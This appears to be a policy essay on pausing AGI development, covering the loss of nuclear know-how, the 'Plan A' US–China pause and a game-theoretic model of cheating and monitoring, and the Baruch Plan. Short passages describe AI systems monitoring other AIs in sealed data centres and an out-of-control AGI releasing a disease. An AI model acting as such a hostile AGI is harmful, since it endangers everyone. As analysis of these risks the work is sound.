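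Many designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing, which gave them a motive to stress the importance of their own judgement. But the minority of designers who favoured one did not deny that tacit knowledge mattered, and the laboratories' computer specialists did not claim that programs could replace it.

If written knowledge were enough to build a bomb, later programmes in countries that had it should have finished much faster than the United States did.

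| Country | Work began | First test | Years | Help with the weapon's design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None from an earlier programme |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | A diagram and detailed description of the American bomb, from the spy Klaus Fuchs |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | More than 20 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None known |
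| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Shredded but legible notes that Soviet advisers left behind |

The Soviet Union and Britain both tried to copy the American bomb. The head of the Soviet design team asked for 70 people, had to explain why he wanted so many, and eventually needed many times that number. The British scientists wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the work of Los Alamos. But none of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not corrode, and they had to repeat many of the experiments. Pakistan reportedly received a complete Chinese design that had worked in a test, but still took several years to master it.

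These figures exaggerate the difficulty of design, because most of each programme's effort went into making plutonium or enriched uranium. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit they cannot separate that effort from the effort spent on design. They also note that every country's first test seems to have succeeded, which would be surprising if the skill were very hard to acquire.

A secret American experiment in the 1960s gives another reason for caution. According to Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb*, the Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons to design an atomic bomb from unclassified sources. They succeeded, but did not build the bomb. Iraq's experience suggests that building a working bomb is harder than designing one on paper. Iraq bought furnaces, presses and weapons-related software abroad, yet it still had no settled design in 1991,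 and one inspector thought the core its designers had in mind might explode if it fell off a desk.

MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that after a long enough halt, even a government with detailed records would need considerable effort to rebuild its weapons, because it would have lost tacit knowledge. Foreign intelligence agencies might notice before it finished. They expect people to remember that the bomb works, and they accept that engineers could learn some of the skills in the nuclear power industry or settle for a cruder weapon. They would therefore combine the loss of skill with controls on nuclear material and efforts to change what governments want. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, also treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of making disarmament last.

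### Fogbank

The United States later lost some of this knowledge by accident. Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* reports that the Y-12 plant in Tennessee finished the last W76 in 1989 and then closed the facility that made Fogbank.

In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, began a programme to extend the life of the W76 and needed more Fogbank. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, the agency had kept few records of how it made the material in the 1980s, and almost everyone with production experience had retired or left. Workers had also dismantled everything except a small pilot plant.

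NNSA recognised the danger and planned to open a new factory in March 2005, leaving two years for practice. It also considered a cheaper substitute that would be easier to make, but dropped the idea because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. Officials who reviewed an earlier warhead programme had already warned that this assumption was often wrong.

The factory opened about a year late, and NNSA had temporarily moved money away from the pilot plant. In March 2007 the agency found problems with the final batches. Despite an emergency effort, it finished the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late. The problems cost NNSA $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop a substitute after all, and $24 million to keep the warhead assembly plant ready during the delay.

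The new Fogbank was too pure. According to The War Zone's summary of a 2009 article in a Los Alamos journal, engineers had reconstructed the process from historical records, but their purification methods removed too much of an impurity that the material needed to work. The original team had never recorded that the impurity mattered, apparently because they didn't know. The engineers solved the problem by deliberately adding the impurity and monitoring its level.

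GAO concluded that NNSA had lost the knowledge of how to make Fogbank. NNSA denied this in a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). It conceded that retirements had complicated the work, but said that new plants for such complex materials always have difficulties. Both accounts are partly right. NNSA still had a recipe, but it was incomplete, and the retired staff probably could not have filled the gap. Their purification process had left enough of the required impurity behind by accident. Some know-how is therefore in the equipment and raw materials, and dismantling a factory destroys that part immediately.

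Fogbank also shows that a rich and determined government can recover lost know-how quickly. The $69 million was about 2% of what NNSA then expected the whole W76 programme to cost. GAO notes that the year's delay almost exactly matched the delay in opening the factory, so lost knowledge may not have been the main cause. NNSA produced good material about a year after it made the problem a priority. The whole effort took eight years, about six of them before the new factory opened.

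Production of plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons, has been much slower to recover. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made up to 2,000 a year until 1989. The US government did not accept another new pit until June 2007, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *1663* (2007), and the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapon "Pit" Production* counted only 29 made for the stockpile since Rocky Flats stopped. Lost know-how is probably not the main reason, since Rocky Flats documented its work in detail and Los Alamos still uses the records. But production at Los Alamos also requires enough suitable laboratory space.

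### Practising during a halt

The United States stopped full-scale nuclear tests in 1992, and Los Alamos has since tried to preserve the skills they required. About 10 to 15 of its staff at a time take a three-year course in weapons science that can fill 20 hours a week. The laboratory has recorded more than 100 videos of experienced staff explaining their work, and it still runs experiments on plutonium that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Even so, Ron Cosimi, a retired test director, says much of what his generation knew is gone.

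People may not notice that know-how has been lost. During an earlier pause in nuclear testing, from 1958 to 1961, designers became more confident in their computer programs as some senior colleagues left. One person MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed recalled that the young staff "really believe" the calculations once the old-timers have gone.

A government that expects to resume forbidden work can therefore slow the loss of know-how by legal means. Governments that distrusted a halt to AGI development would have good reason to do the same, by keeping trained teams working on whatever the rules allowed.

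### Which AI knowledge would survive

Nobody has stopped developing AI for long enough to show how fast the skills fade, so the evidence from nuclear weapons is only a guide.

Published papers and public code would survive almost any halt, although engineers might have to rewrite the code for different chips after twenty years. The leading companies' unpublished methods are more likely to be lost, since fewer people have copies.

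Downloadable model weights are even more durable in practice, because they are a finished product. A bomb design only describes what an engineer has to make, whereas people can run a downloaded model without knowing how to train one. Developers can also continue training an old model instead of starting again.

Judging by China's slow progress, chip-making is the skill most like bomb-making. If every advanced chip factory closed, the staff would probably lose much of their skill, and some of what made the processes work would disappear with the machines, as happened with Fogbank. The loss would be smaller if factories kept making simpler chips for cars and household electronics, just as nuclear power stations help preserve some of the skills needed for weapons.

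It is harder to judge whether the experience of running a large training project can be lost. Big clusters break down often. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that training its largest model on 16,384 GPUs stopped 466 times in 54 days, mostly because of hardware faults. Engineers learn from such work how to tell a broken chip from a mistake in the method, and they probably write down only part of what they learn.

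People quickly learned how to train large models the first time. OpenAI went from GPT-2 to GPT-4 in four years, learning how to train at each new scale as it went. A later team with enough chips would have the published papers and know that the approach works, so it would probably need less than four years. Rebuilding the chip industry would probably take much longer.

Whether know-how is lost also depends on the design of the halt. Under Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, many engineers would legally stay in practice by doing supervised training runs and working on existing models. Dismantling the chips would end most of that practice, which is another argument for doing so, besides the longer warning it would give of a breakout.

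### AI models as carriers of know-how

MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument depends on a contrast between written knowledge, which people can copy, and tacit knowledge, which each new group has to re-create. AI models blur this contrast. A model learns to write and correct code through training, and nobody can write that ability down as a complete set of rules, but anyone can copy the file that contains it.

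AI can already help people recover written knowledge. Los Alamos has built a chatbot called Terrier that searches more than two million documents about nuclear weapons and answers questions with the relevant records. Staff calculated that a person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue and index eighty years of the laboratory's papers. Terrier would have been useful to the Fogbank engineers, but it could not have found the impurity in the records because nobody had written it down.

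Relearning a lost skill also means filling in what the documents leave out. OpenAI's *PaperBench* (2025) tested something close to this by asking AI agents to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers without the original code. The best agent earned 21% of the marks. On three of the papers, people with doctoral training in machine learning earned 41% after 48 hours of work. Models have improved greatly since then, and companies report that their models now speed up AI research. Raschka estimates that the best downloadable models are months behind the best public ones, so people who resumed work after a halt could have a very capable assistant from the first day.

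A downloadable model has probably learned little about methods that companies never published, and its users would need chips to test its suggestions. But in software, a model can write an experiment, run it and try again, which is how human researchers acquire much of their skill. In a chip factory, people have to run the experiments on real machines, and there is much less evidence that models could replace experienced staff. Anyone planning a halt that leaves today's models in circulation should therefore not assume that software skills will disappear, though chip-making skills are more likely to fade.

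### How long forgetting takes

If experts' ages were spread evenly over a 40-year career and nobody trained replacements, a quarter would retire within ten years and half within twenty. AI researchers tend to be young, so more of them would remain. They would get out of practice before they retired, but a government could hire them back and let them relearn. Small groups can disperse much faster. Nearly all the people who knew how to make Fogbank were gone within about eleven years.

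Know-how begins to fade only once people stop practising, so its loss cannot help start a halt. On the first day, all the experts are available and their skills are fresh, so a breakout would be quickest then. If the halt holds, rebuilding should gradually take longer, giving other governments more time to respond. Until then, they have to rely on inspections, control of the chips and the threat of force, probably for at least a decade.

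Forgetting would also be uneven, because a secret laboratory that never stopped work would keep its staff in practice while everyone else's skills declined. After twenty years, it might be one of the few places where people still knew how to train a large model, and the governments trying to find it would have fewer experts who could recognise what it was doing.

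## A five-year pause between the United States and China

Lost skills would help protect a halt only after a decade or more, and some planners do not want a halt to last that long. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts were used in the simulation of attacks on AI computing, published a plan for a shorter one. Its *AI 2040* recommends, rather than predicts, "Plan A", a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) names Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, among the plan's six authors.

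### What the two countries would agree

In the scenario, the two governments reach an agreement in 2029. Neither trusts the other, so each must be able to check what the other is doing. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author wrote some of the scenario's text, both governments would order the few companies that make AI chips to supply only licensed customers. They would trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for large data centres, which the plan estimates would find 98.5% of them. Owners would then move the chips to sites where the other country's inspectors could install monitoring equipment, which would take one or two years to develop.

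Under Plan A, AI companies would also have to publish continuous logs of their research, though not of their customers' conversations. In an interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo said that if government auditors came once a month, a company would have a month to cheat between visits, and the auditors might mistake dangerous training for harmless safety work. Rival companies would have the expertise to spot a violation in the logs and a motive to report it.

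Development would continue into the 2030s under a capability limit that both countries raised together. In 2035 they would pause at AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field. Companies could run huge numbers of these systems and keep adding chips, but could not train anything more capable. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would stop development much earlier, and for as long as necessary.

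### How the pause would end

During the pause, the expert-level AIs would work on the alignment problem inside sealed data centres, with AIs from other companies watching them. In the scenario, people trust the AIs enough around 2040 to give them the final say over things like nuclear weapons, and work on superintelligence resumes soon afterwards. If nobody has solved the alignment problem by then, the pause can continue indefinitely.

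The plan is meant to avoid depending on that. Astral Codex Ten points out that arms-control agreements tend to collapse, and that better algorithms will eventually let people train dangerous AI on a few scattered machines. A government might also secretly use the 1.5% of chips that inspectors missed. According to the plan's calculations, such a project would need more than ten years to produce a runaway improvement in AI, and the AI Futures Project gives it less than a 10% chance of winning.

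The agreement itself is more fragile. *AI 2040* estimates a 48% chance that it would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years, according to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. If the risk is the same every year, the chance over a five-year pause is 28%.

If the agreement collapsed, the situation would be more dangerous than if the countries had never made it, because they would have many more chips. Kokotajlo's example is a race to superintelligence that would have taken a year in 2029 but takes perhaps a month in 2033. Plan A would therefore let each country destroy the data centres the other had built since the agreement. New chips would need regular licences from the rival country, like the chips that Petrie designed. The United States could also build its data centres in Mongolia, and China could build its own in Canada. If each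 country seized the other's data centres there, it would be less likely to start a world war than if it bombed them on the other's soil.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* doubts that governments would use this power. A country that destroyed a cheat's data centres would expect to lose its own, so fear of retaliation would discourage punishment, just as it discourages a nuclear first strike. To prevent quick rebuilding, the punishing country would also have to destroy the cheat's chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

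Kokotajlo wants destroying data centres to have severe consequences for the government that does it, so that nobody does it over a trade dispute. He expects a government to accept those consequences if the alternative is losing all its power. This is plausible when the danger is obvious. Kokotajlo concedes that when the danger is doubtful, other governments might let the violator go ahead and hope for the best.

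### How a follower catches up

A country can respond to cheating only if it finds out in time. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) modelled how much time a country would have during a pause like Plan A's.

The model has a leader, the country with the more capable AI, and a follower, which starts six months behind. The follower improves through its own research and through diffusion, the knowledge it picks up from the leader. When the follower cheats, the response window is the time it needs to catch up with the leader, minus any time the leader needs to restart its programme. Gan counts this window from the start of the cheating, not from its detection.

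If L is the leader's capability and B is the follower's, the follower's monthly progress is

dB/dt = r × e^(γt) × φ(B)/φ(0) + δ × (L − B).

The first term is the follower's own research. It starts from a base speed r and grows at the rate γ as the country adds chips. The factor φ(B)/φ(0) accounts for better AI making research more productive. The second term is diffusion, which closes a share δ of the remaining gap each month.

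Suppose the leader pauses and the follower, 100 points behind, cheats immediately. With Gan's numbers, diffusion closes the gap by 10.6 points a month at first, and the follower's own research closes it by 2.4. Diffusion then slows because the follower has less left to learn, so its own research accounts for a larger share of its progress. A follower six months behind therefore needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

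If both countries comply for two years before the follower cheats, the gap is still 100 points, but both have added chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed rises with its square root, so research speed doubles every year. After two years, the follower's own research starts at 9.7 points a month instead of 2.4, and the follower catches up in 5.74 months. The leader's time to respond has halved, but an observer who compared only the two countries' best AI systems would not see this.

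### What it costs to deter cheating

Gan then asks whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring to make cheating unattractive. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if they race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't respond in time, but only 1.0 if inspectors catch it and the rival restarts. If the chance of detection is p, cheating is worth

3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p.

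This falls to 2.5, the payoff from complying, when p is 32%.

Inspectors find violations at random, at an average rate of m per month, so their chance of finding one within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). For that chance to reach 32%, m × w must be 0.383, so halving the window doubles the monitoring needed. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m, and complying is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept an m above 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556. The window must then be at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556 = 6.89 months.

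| Months into the pause | Response window | Cost of enough monitoring | What remains of the 1.5 gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The window shrinks to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the monitoring would cost more than the agreement was worth to either country. If the leader needed one month to restart its programme, this point would come earlier, at month 14.8. If it needed two months, the point would come at month 10.9.

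Doubling the cost of monitoring rules out cooperation from the start, because the window would have to be 13.8 months and it is only 12. In Gan's example of a three-year pause, halving the cost keeps the agreement worthwhile through month 31.8, after which the leader would restart on schedule before a cheat could catch up. By the same equation, cooperation in a five-year pause at half the cost would end at about month 37.

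The agreement could also last longer if it required the follower to match the leader's safety research and let inspectors verify this. Gan estimates that this would cut the risk of catastrophe under a three-year pause by about a third. Including this reduction in the payoffs makes cooperation more valuable and cheating less tempting, so a window of 5.44 months is enough and the agreement lasts through month 25.5.

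### How much depends on the assumptions

These dates are illustrative. Gan says there is no evidence to base the model's values for survival and strategic control on, and the 12-month catch-up time is a judgement by the AI Futures Project.

The assumed cost of monitoring looks high. Even on the first day, it uses up more than half the gain from cooperating. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that devices for monitoring traffic inside a data centre would add about 0.2% to 1.5% to the data centre's cost. Governments that feared extinction would surely pay that. But the price of the hardware is only a lower limit on the cost of monitoring, because equipment in declared data centres cannot find an undeclared one, and Gan leaves out the security risk of letting a rival inspect so much.

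Gan's standard for deterrence is also low. With a 32% chance of detection, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. To reduce that to 10% on the first day, the countries would have to spend 5.2, more than three times what they gain from the agreement. The model identifies when a government with these payoffs has no reason to cheat, but a government that wants to win more than Gan assumes might still do so.

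The leader must also be willing to restart after it catches the follower cheating. Gan's payoffs assume that a race has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe, but in a separate simulation of AI development by Gan the figure is 80%. A leader that believed the 80% figure would rather fall behind than join the race, so the follower could cheat without fear of a response. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, and the threat to restart becomes believable after 6.1 months. The agreement works only from then until month 10.4. Forethought's doubt about destroying data centres is similar, since that response would also hurt the country that made it.

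Overtaking a paused leader may also not give the follower a lasting advantage. In one of Gan's runs, the follower cheats from the start of a three-year pause, nobody stops it, and it overtakes the leader. The leader restarts on schedule and still reaches expert-beating AI first, in month 39.6. The shrinking window matters most if a country can use a temporary lead, for example to disable its rival's programme.

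### Whether Plan A could last five years

If computing power grew as fast as Gan assumes, cooperation would stop being worthwhile with more than three years of a five-year pause left. But under Plan A, computing power would grow much more slowly during the pause. Forethought quotes one of the plan's supplements, in which the world's stock of AI computing power grows about fivefold a year until 2033 and then by 26% to 100% a year. At the middle of that range, the stock would double about every 18 months.

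Refitting Gan's model to the slower rate while keeping everything else the same, including the 12-month catch-up time, gives much later dates. The last column of the table applies to two equally capable countries. In that case, Gan assumes that a country that cheats needs to gain a lead equal to 12 months of full-speed progress.

| Growth in computing power | Last month of cooperation, follower six months behind | Last month of cooperation, equal countries |
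|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 6 months (Gan) | 18.9 | 12.4 |
| Doubles every 18 months (middle of Plan A's range) | About 51 | About 32 |
| None | No limit | No limit |

A 60-month pause needs deterrence only until about month 53, because a country that started cheating later would not catch up before the restart. With a clear leader and slow growth, Plan A would deter cheating for nearly that long. But the column for equal countries is probably closer to the scenario, because Plan A would make all research public and let China build far more chips, and Forethought expects China to have nearly caught up. On those assumptions, the agreement would stop being worthwhile almost two years too early.

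Plan A would also pause at a more dangerous point than Gan's example, which freezes AI when it can automate machine-learning engineering. Plan A waits until AI beats the top experts in every field. In Gan's model, research at that level is ten times as fast for the same computing power. A follower would need only about three months to close the same gap in capability, so at Gan's monitoring cost the agreement would not be worthwhile even on the first day. It could still work with much cheaper monitoring, or with public research logs that let others detect cheating within days.

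### Capping the number of chips

Gan's result that the window shrinks to nothing holds only if computing power keeps growing. If the countries stopped adding chips when the pause began, a follower that cheated in the fifth year would need as long to catch up as one that cheated on the first day. Capping chips would therefore keep the window from shrinking, but it would not lengthen one that was too short to begin with.

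A cap on computing power would also make a collapse of the pause less dangerous. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times more computing power makes a runaway improvement in AI about five times faster. Under Plan A, computing power grows roughly 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. An improvement that would have taken a year in 2030 could take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Under a cap, countries that returned to racing would first have to build more data centres.

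Kokotajlo argues for letting the number of chips grow because extra chips would drive economic growth and let developers use safer but less efficient kinds of AI. Growth in chips can also be reversed by destroying data centres if something goes wrong, unlike the invention of an algorithm. Even so, Kokotajlo would be "very happy" with a version of Plan A that banned new data centres and allowed more progress in software.

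That version would replace one source of erosion with another. Gan's model holds algorithms fixed except where they are reflected in a country's best AI, but better algorithms would shorten the response window, just as they would erode the limit on training compute. Plan A already has this problem, because companies could still research methods too dangerous to use, as long as they published them, and a cheat could then adopt all of those methods at once. To keep the response window from shrinking, the countries would have to restrict both chips and research, as Scher and colleagues propose.

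Forethought isn't sure whether it is safer to hold back hardware or software, but would start by limiting hardware because that choice is easier to reverse. If the limit proved unnecessary, the two countries could build more data centres within a few years. But if they built the data centres first and then found they could not detect cheating quickly enough, they would have to persuade their citizens to give up a large part of the economy.

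## Who would hold the power to enforce

Plan A would have two rivals police each other. In 1946, American officials considered giving all the dangerous work on atomic energy to an international body instead. The United States had the only atomic bombs, but its experts expected that lead to shrink greatly within five to twenty years. A committee under Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, asked five consultants how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, the head of a government electricity agency, led the group, which included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. They produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

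### Why its authors rejected inspection alone

The consultants first tried to design an inspection system, but came to agree unanimously that inspection could not be the main safeguard if countries kept their own uranium mines, enrichment plants and reactors. Most of the work needed to make a bomb is also needed to produce nuclear power, so inspectors at a lawful plant would have to work out what its owners meant to do with the product.

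This would take a great many inspectors. Barnard and colleagues cited an estimate of 300 for a single enrichment plant. Inspectors would have to check people as well as meters, including where scientists worked and probably what students were doing. The consultants doubted that able people would want such a dreary job, or that Americans would tolerate foreigners prying into their factories any better than other people would. Inspectors who did no research of their own would fall behind, and might not recognise a factory that used an unfamiliar method.

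The main objection was political. Each country would suspect the others of cheating, and so would have a reason to start its own secret programme.

Later experience in Iraq supported part of this argument, since inspectors did much better there after the Security Council banned the country from having any enrichment plants.

### What the authority would own and run

The consultants wanted a new United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority, to carry out the dangerous activities instead of individual countries. It would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, do all the mining and refining, and run the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium. Only the agency could do research on atomic explosives. With a licence, countries and companies could still use radioactive materials in medicine and run small research reactors.

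Detection would then be much simpler, because if the Authority alone may mine uranium, anyone else's mine is a violation, whatever its owner intends. The consultants thought a secret programme would need so many conspicuous steps between the mine and the bomb that no country could hide them all.

The plan relied on uranium being the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. The consultants admitted that control would be vastly harder if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron. Specialised AI chips are a little like uranium in this respect, but an authority that owned them all would have to keep extending its monopoly to more common hardware as algorithms improved.

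The 1946 plan also had a technical weakness. The consultants who wrote it thought the Authority could "denature" nuclear fuel, making it unsuitable for bombs but still usable in power stations, so that countries could run some of the stations themselves. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that this isn't technically possible. The plan did allow for such mistakes by having the Authority constantly re-examine which activities were dangerous.

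The Authority would have owned a lot of property but had almost no force. To enter a suspected secret site, it might have had to persuade an international court to ask the host country for access. Any United Nations guard at the plants would have been little more than a token. The plan relied instead on spreading the plants among many countries, so that if one country seized those on its territory, the others would have similar plants on theirs and it would gain no head start. A seizure was also meant to give every other country a clear warning, but the plan could not physically stop a great power.

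### The dispute over vetoes and punishment

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch kept much of the consultants' plan but left more of the mining and refining to private companies. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), he also went much further than the consultants by adding automatic punishment for violators.

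The five permanent members of the Security Council could each veto any punishment, including their own. In *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch (1946) demanded that they give up the veto in atomic matters. He estimated that a country that seized a plant from the proposed international atomic authority might have a bomb in 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which would leave too little time for a long debate. Under his plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the whole system was working.

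Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban atomic weapons first and destroy existing ones within three months. Each government would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would remain. That November, Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, but only within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. His cables appear in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

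Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto probably had no strategic value, because the only real sanction would have been the threat of war. If the Soviet Union had seized a plant, the United States could have attacked it with or without a vote. If the United States had broken the rules while it still had the only bombs, no vote would have given the other members the means to punish it. Baruch's change would have affected who could authorise punishment, but not the fact that only one country could carry it out.

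### Why the Soviet Union refused

The plan required the Soviet Union to disclose its secrets well before the United States gave up its bombs. A survey of Soviet uranium would come first, and American factories could keep making bombs in the meantime. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that the plan required it to give up both at the start. The United States could have learned a great deal this way and then withdrawn with very little loss.

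Inspectors would also have found the sites that American bombers would need to hit. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure American officials would have looked to Soviet officials like preparation for an attack. Soviet officials also did not expect the Authority to be neutral, since the United States and its allies dominated the United Nations. The physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation, predicted that the international body would in practice probably be American.

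Better terms might not have changed the result. Stalin began a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given it up. Gromyko also thought Stalin had understood that Truman would not give up American weapons. OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, confirms that American leaders wanted to keep the bomb as a deterrent because they were rapidly demobilizing. On 31 December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's proposals while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council made the vote meaningless.

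Some Americans then wanted their country to enforce a monopoly by itself. In 1949, the military analyst George Eliot proposed giving the Soviet Union an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants bombed. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell had also called for threatening war. The obstacles, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, were that the United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, that it didn't know where to aim them, and that the Soviet army would probably have occupied much of Europe in response. Many officials also believed they had years to spare, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

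Even a successful attack would probably have needed repeating. The United States was the only country with atomic weapons for four years, and that did not give it nearly enough power to keep everyone else from getting them.

### From repeated enforcement to lasting power

An actor that wanted to stop AGI development everywhere would need far more power than the United States had in 1947. The reasoning goes like this:

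1. The effect of a single act wears off as people rebuild or find better methods.
2. If the danger outlasts the effect, somebody must be able to act again, for as long as the danger lasts.
3. The act must work against every state that could build AGI, including the strongest.
4. No state can be able to defeat the enforcer, because that state could then ignore the ban.
5. The enforcer therefore has lasting power over every other state, at least where AI is concerned.

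The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls something close to this a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (2006) defines the term as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and has effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A singleton could be a dictatorship or a democratic world republic.

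Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) explains why people might want a global enforcer. Suppose somebody invents a technology that lets a small group easily destroy civilisation. To survive, the world might need policing with enough surveillance to catch almost every attempt, and global governance with enough authority to bind every state. Bostrom acknowledges that the same surveillance and authority could help a tyrant stay in power.

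An AGI enforcer need not be a full singleton. It might have no power over taxes or borders, and its founders could try to limit it in several ways.

The enforcer's mandate could have a time limit. If researchers solve the alignment problem before the first delay runs out, nobody needs to act again. But somebody must judge whether the danger has passed, and an enforcer that makes this judgement itself has a reason to keep finding danger. If other countries must instead agree to renew the mandate, the ban may lapse while the danger remains.

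The enforcer's only power might be to switch off chips, for example by refusing to renew the licences that Petrie's design requires. That is much less frightening than an army, but it would still give the enforcer strong leverage over a country whose hospitals and banks depended on those chips. The enforcer could threaten to switch them off unless the country met demands unrelated to AGI.

Several countries could share the power to enforce. The United States and Israel have been able to attack Iran's nuclear programme repeatedly without ruling the world, because Iran is relatively weak. But the countries most likely to build AGI are the United States and China, and nobody can bomb either of them repeatedly without suffering unacceptable losses. If the two police each other, neither is supreme, but either can break the agreement and resist punishment. If they stay united, other countries have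 little protection from them, and an Indian or Brazilian government might see little difference between the two of them and a single country that could destroy its data centres.

Consent is the most attractive limit on an enforcer's power. If every state willingly accepts inspection, the enforcer hardly needs force. Existing agencies give some idea of how much consent can achieve.

### What inspectors cannot compel

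The IAEA began work in 1957, five years after the United Nations dissolved the commission that had debated Baruch's plan. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) describes the agency as much weaker than the Authority would have been, but suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a monopoly. The agency checks nuclear material under agreements with the states concerned. If a state refuses, the agency can report the matter to the Security Council, but it has no soldiers to force entry. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next month and tested a bomb in 2006.

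Chemical-weapons inspectors have stronger legal rights. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the host has no right to refuse. No member used this power in the convention's first 25 years. Ordinary inspections still achieved a lot, and by July 2023 members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles.

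Syria joined the convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. Investigators later concluded that its forces had used sarin in 2017 and chlorine in 2018. The other members suspended Syria's right to vote in the organisation, but they could do little more without the Security Council, where Russia and China had already vetoed sanctions on Syria over chemical weapons in February 2017. Baruch had feared that the veto would protect violators in this way.

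These agencies have probably prevented many violations without being anything like a singleton. They work because most members want the rules to succeed, and because powerful countries sometimes add threats of their own. They also fail against a determined government with a powerful ally. The world can survive a few failures with chemical weapons. But if one secret superintelligence project could be fatal, a system that stops most countries is not enough, and Baruch's dispute over who may force the rest to comply arises again.

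The world could do without a strict ban if it could defend itself against any dangerous AGI. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes is pessimistic about this in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022). He argues that friendly AGIs would not automatically protect people from hostile ones, partly because attacking is often easier than defending. An out-of-control AGI might release a disease, for example, and its opponents would have to protect everyone who could catch it. Careful people would also keep their AGIs within the law and might not trust them with drastic measures, whereas a hostile AGI would have no such limits. If Byrnes is right, somebody has to stop dangerous projects before they produce an AGI, which requires much more monitoring than responding afterwards.

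MIRI essentially answers the charge that a halt would be authoritarian by saying that it would affect few people directly. That answer is good for the early years of the agreement its researchers drafted, but weaker if the limits later fall and bring more people under inspection. The ban on research also comes closer than the agreement's other parts to controlling what people may write and teach.

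### Critch and Yudkowsky on who runs the system

In June 2022, Andrew Critch proposed a way to avoid giving so much power to one actor. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* separates the result that people want from the way they reach it. Critch's example of a result is an "AI immune system", in which the internet would become much more secure and a network of devices would use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seemed to be running a rogue AI.

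If one institution imposed such enforcement on the world, that would be a pivotal act. Critch would rather have many states and companies each build part of it gradually. A laboratory that planned to do all of it alone would frighten its competitors into racing, and would have to hire people willing to violate other people's property and borders. Those employees might later turn on the laboratory itself. Critch admitted that coordinating the slower process would be very difficult, and did not promise that it would succeed.

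In a scathing reply, Yudkowsky asked about the "global dictatorship" that would operate the pulse devices and monitor every computer in the world. He asked how much violence it would use against countries that refused to be monitored, and how anyone could be sure it would stay friendly to its citizens. He said he meant "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans are. He thought Critch's version sounded gentler because it was vague.

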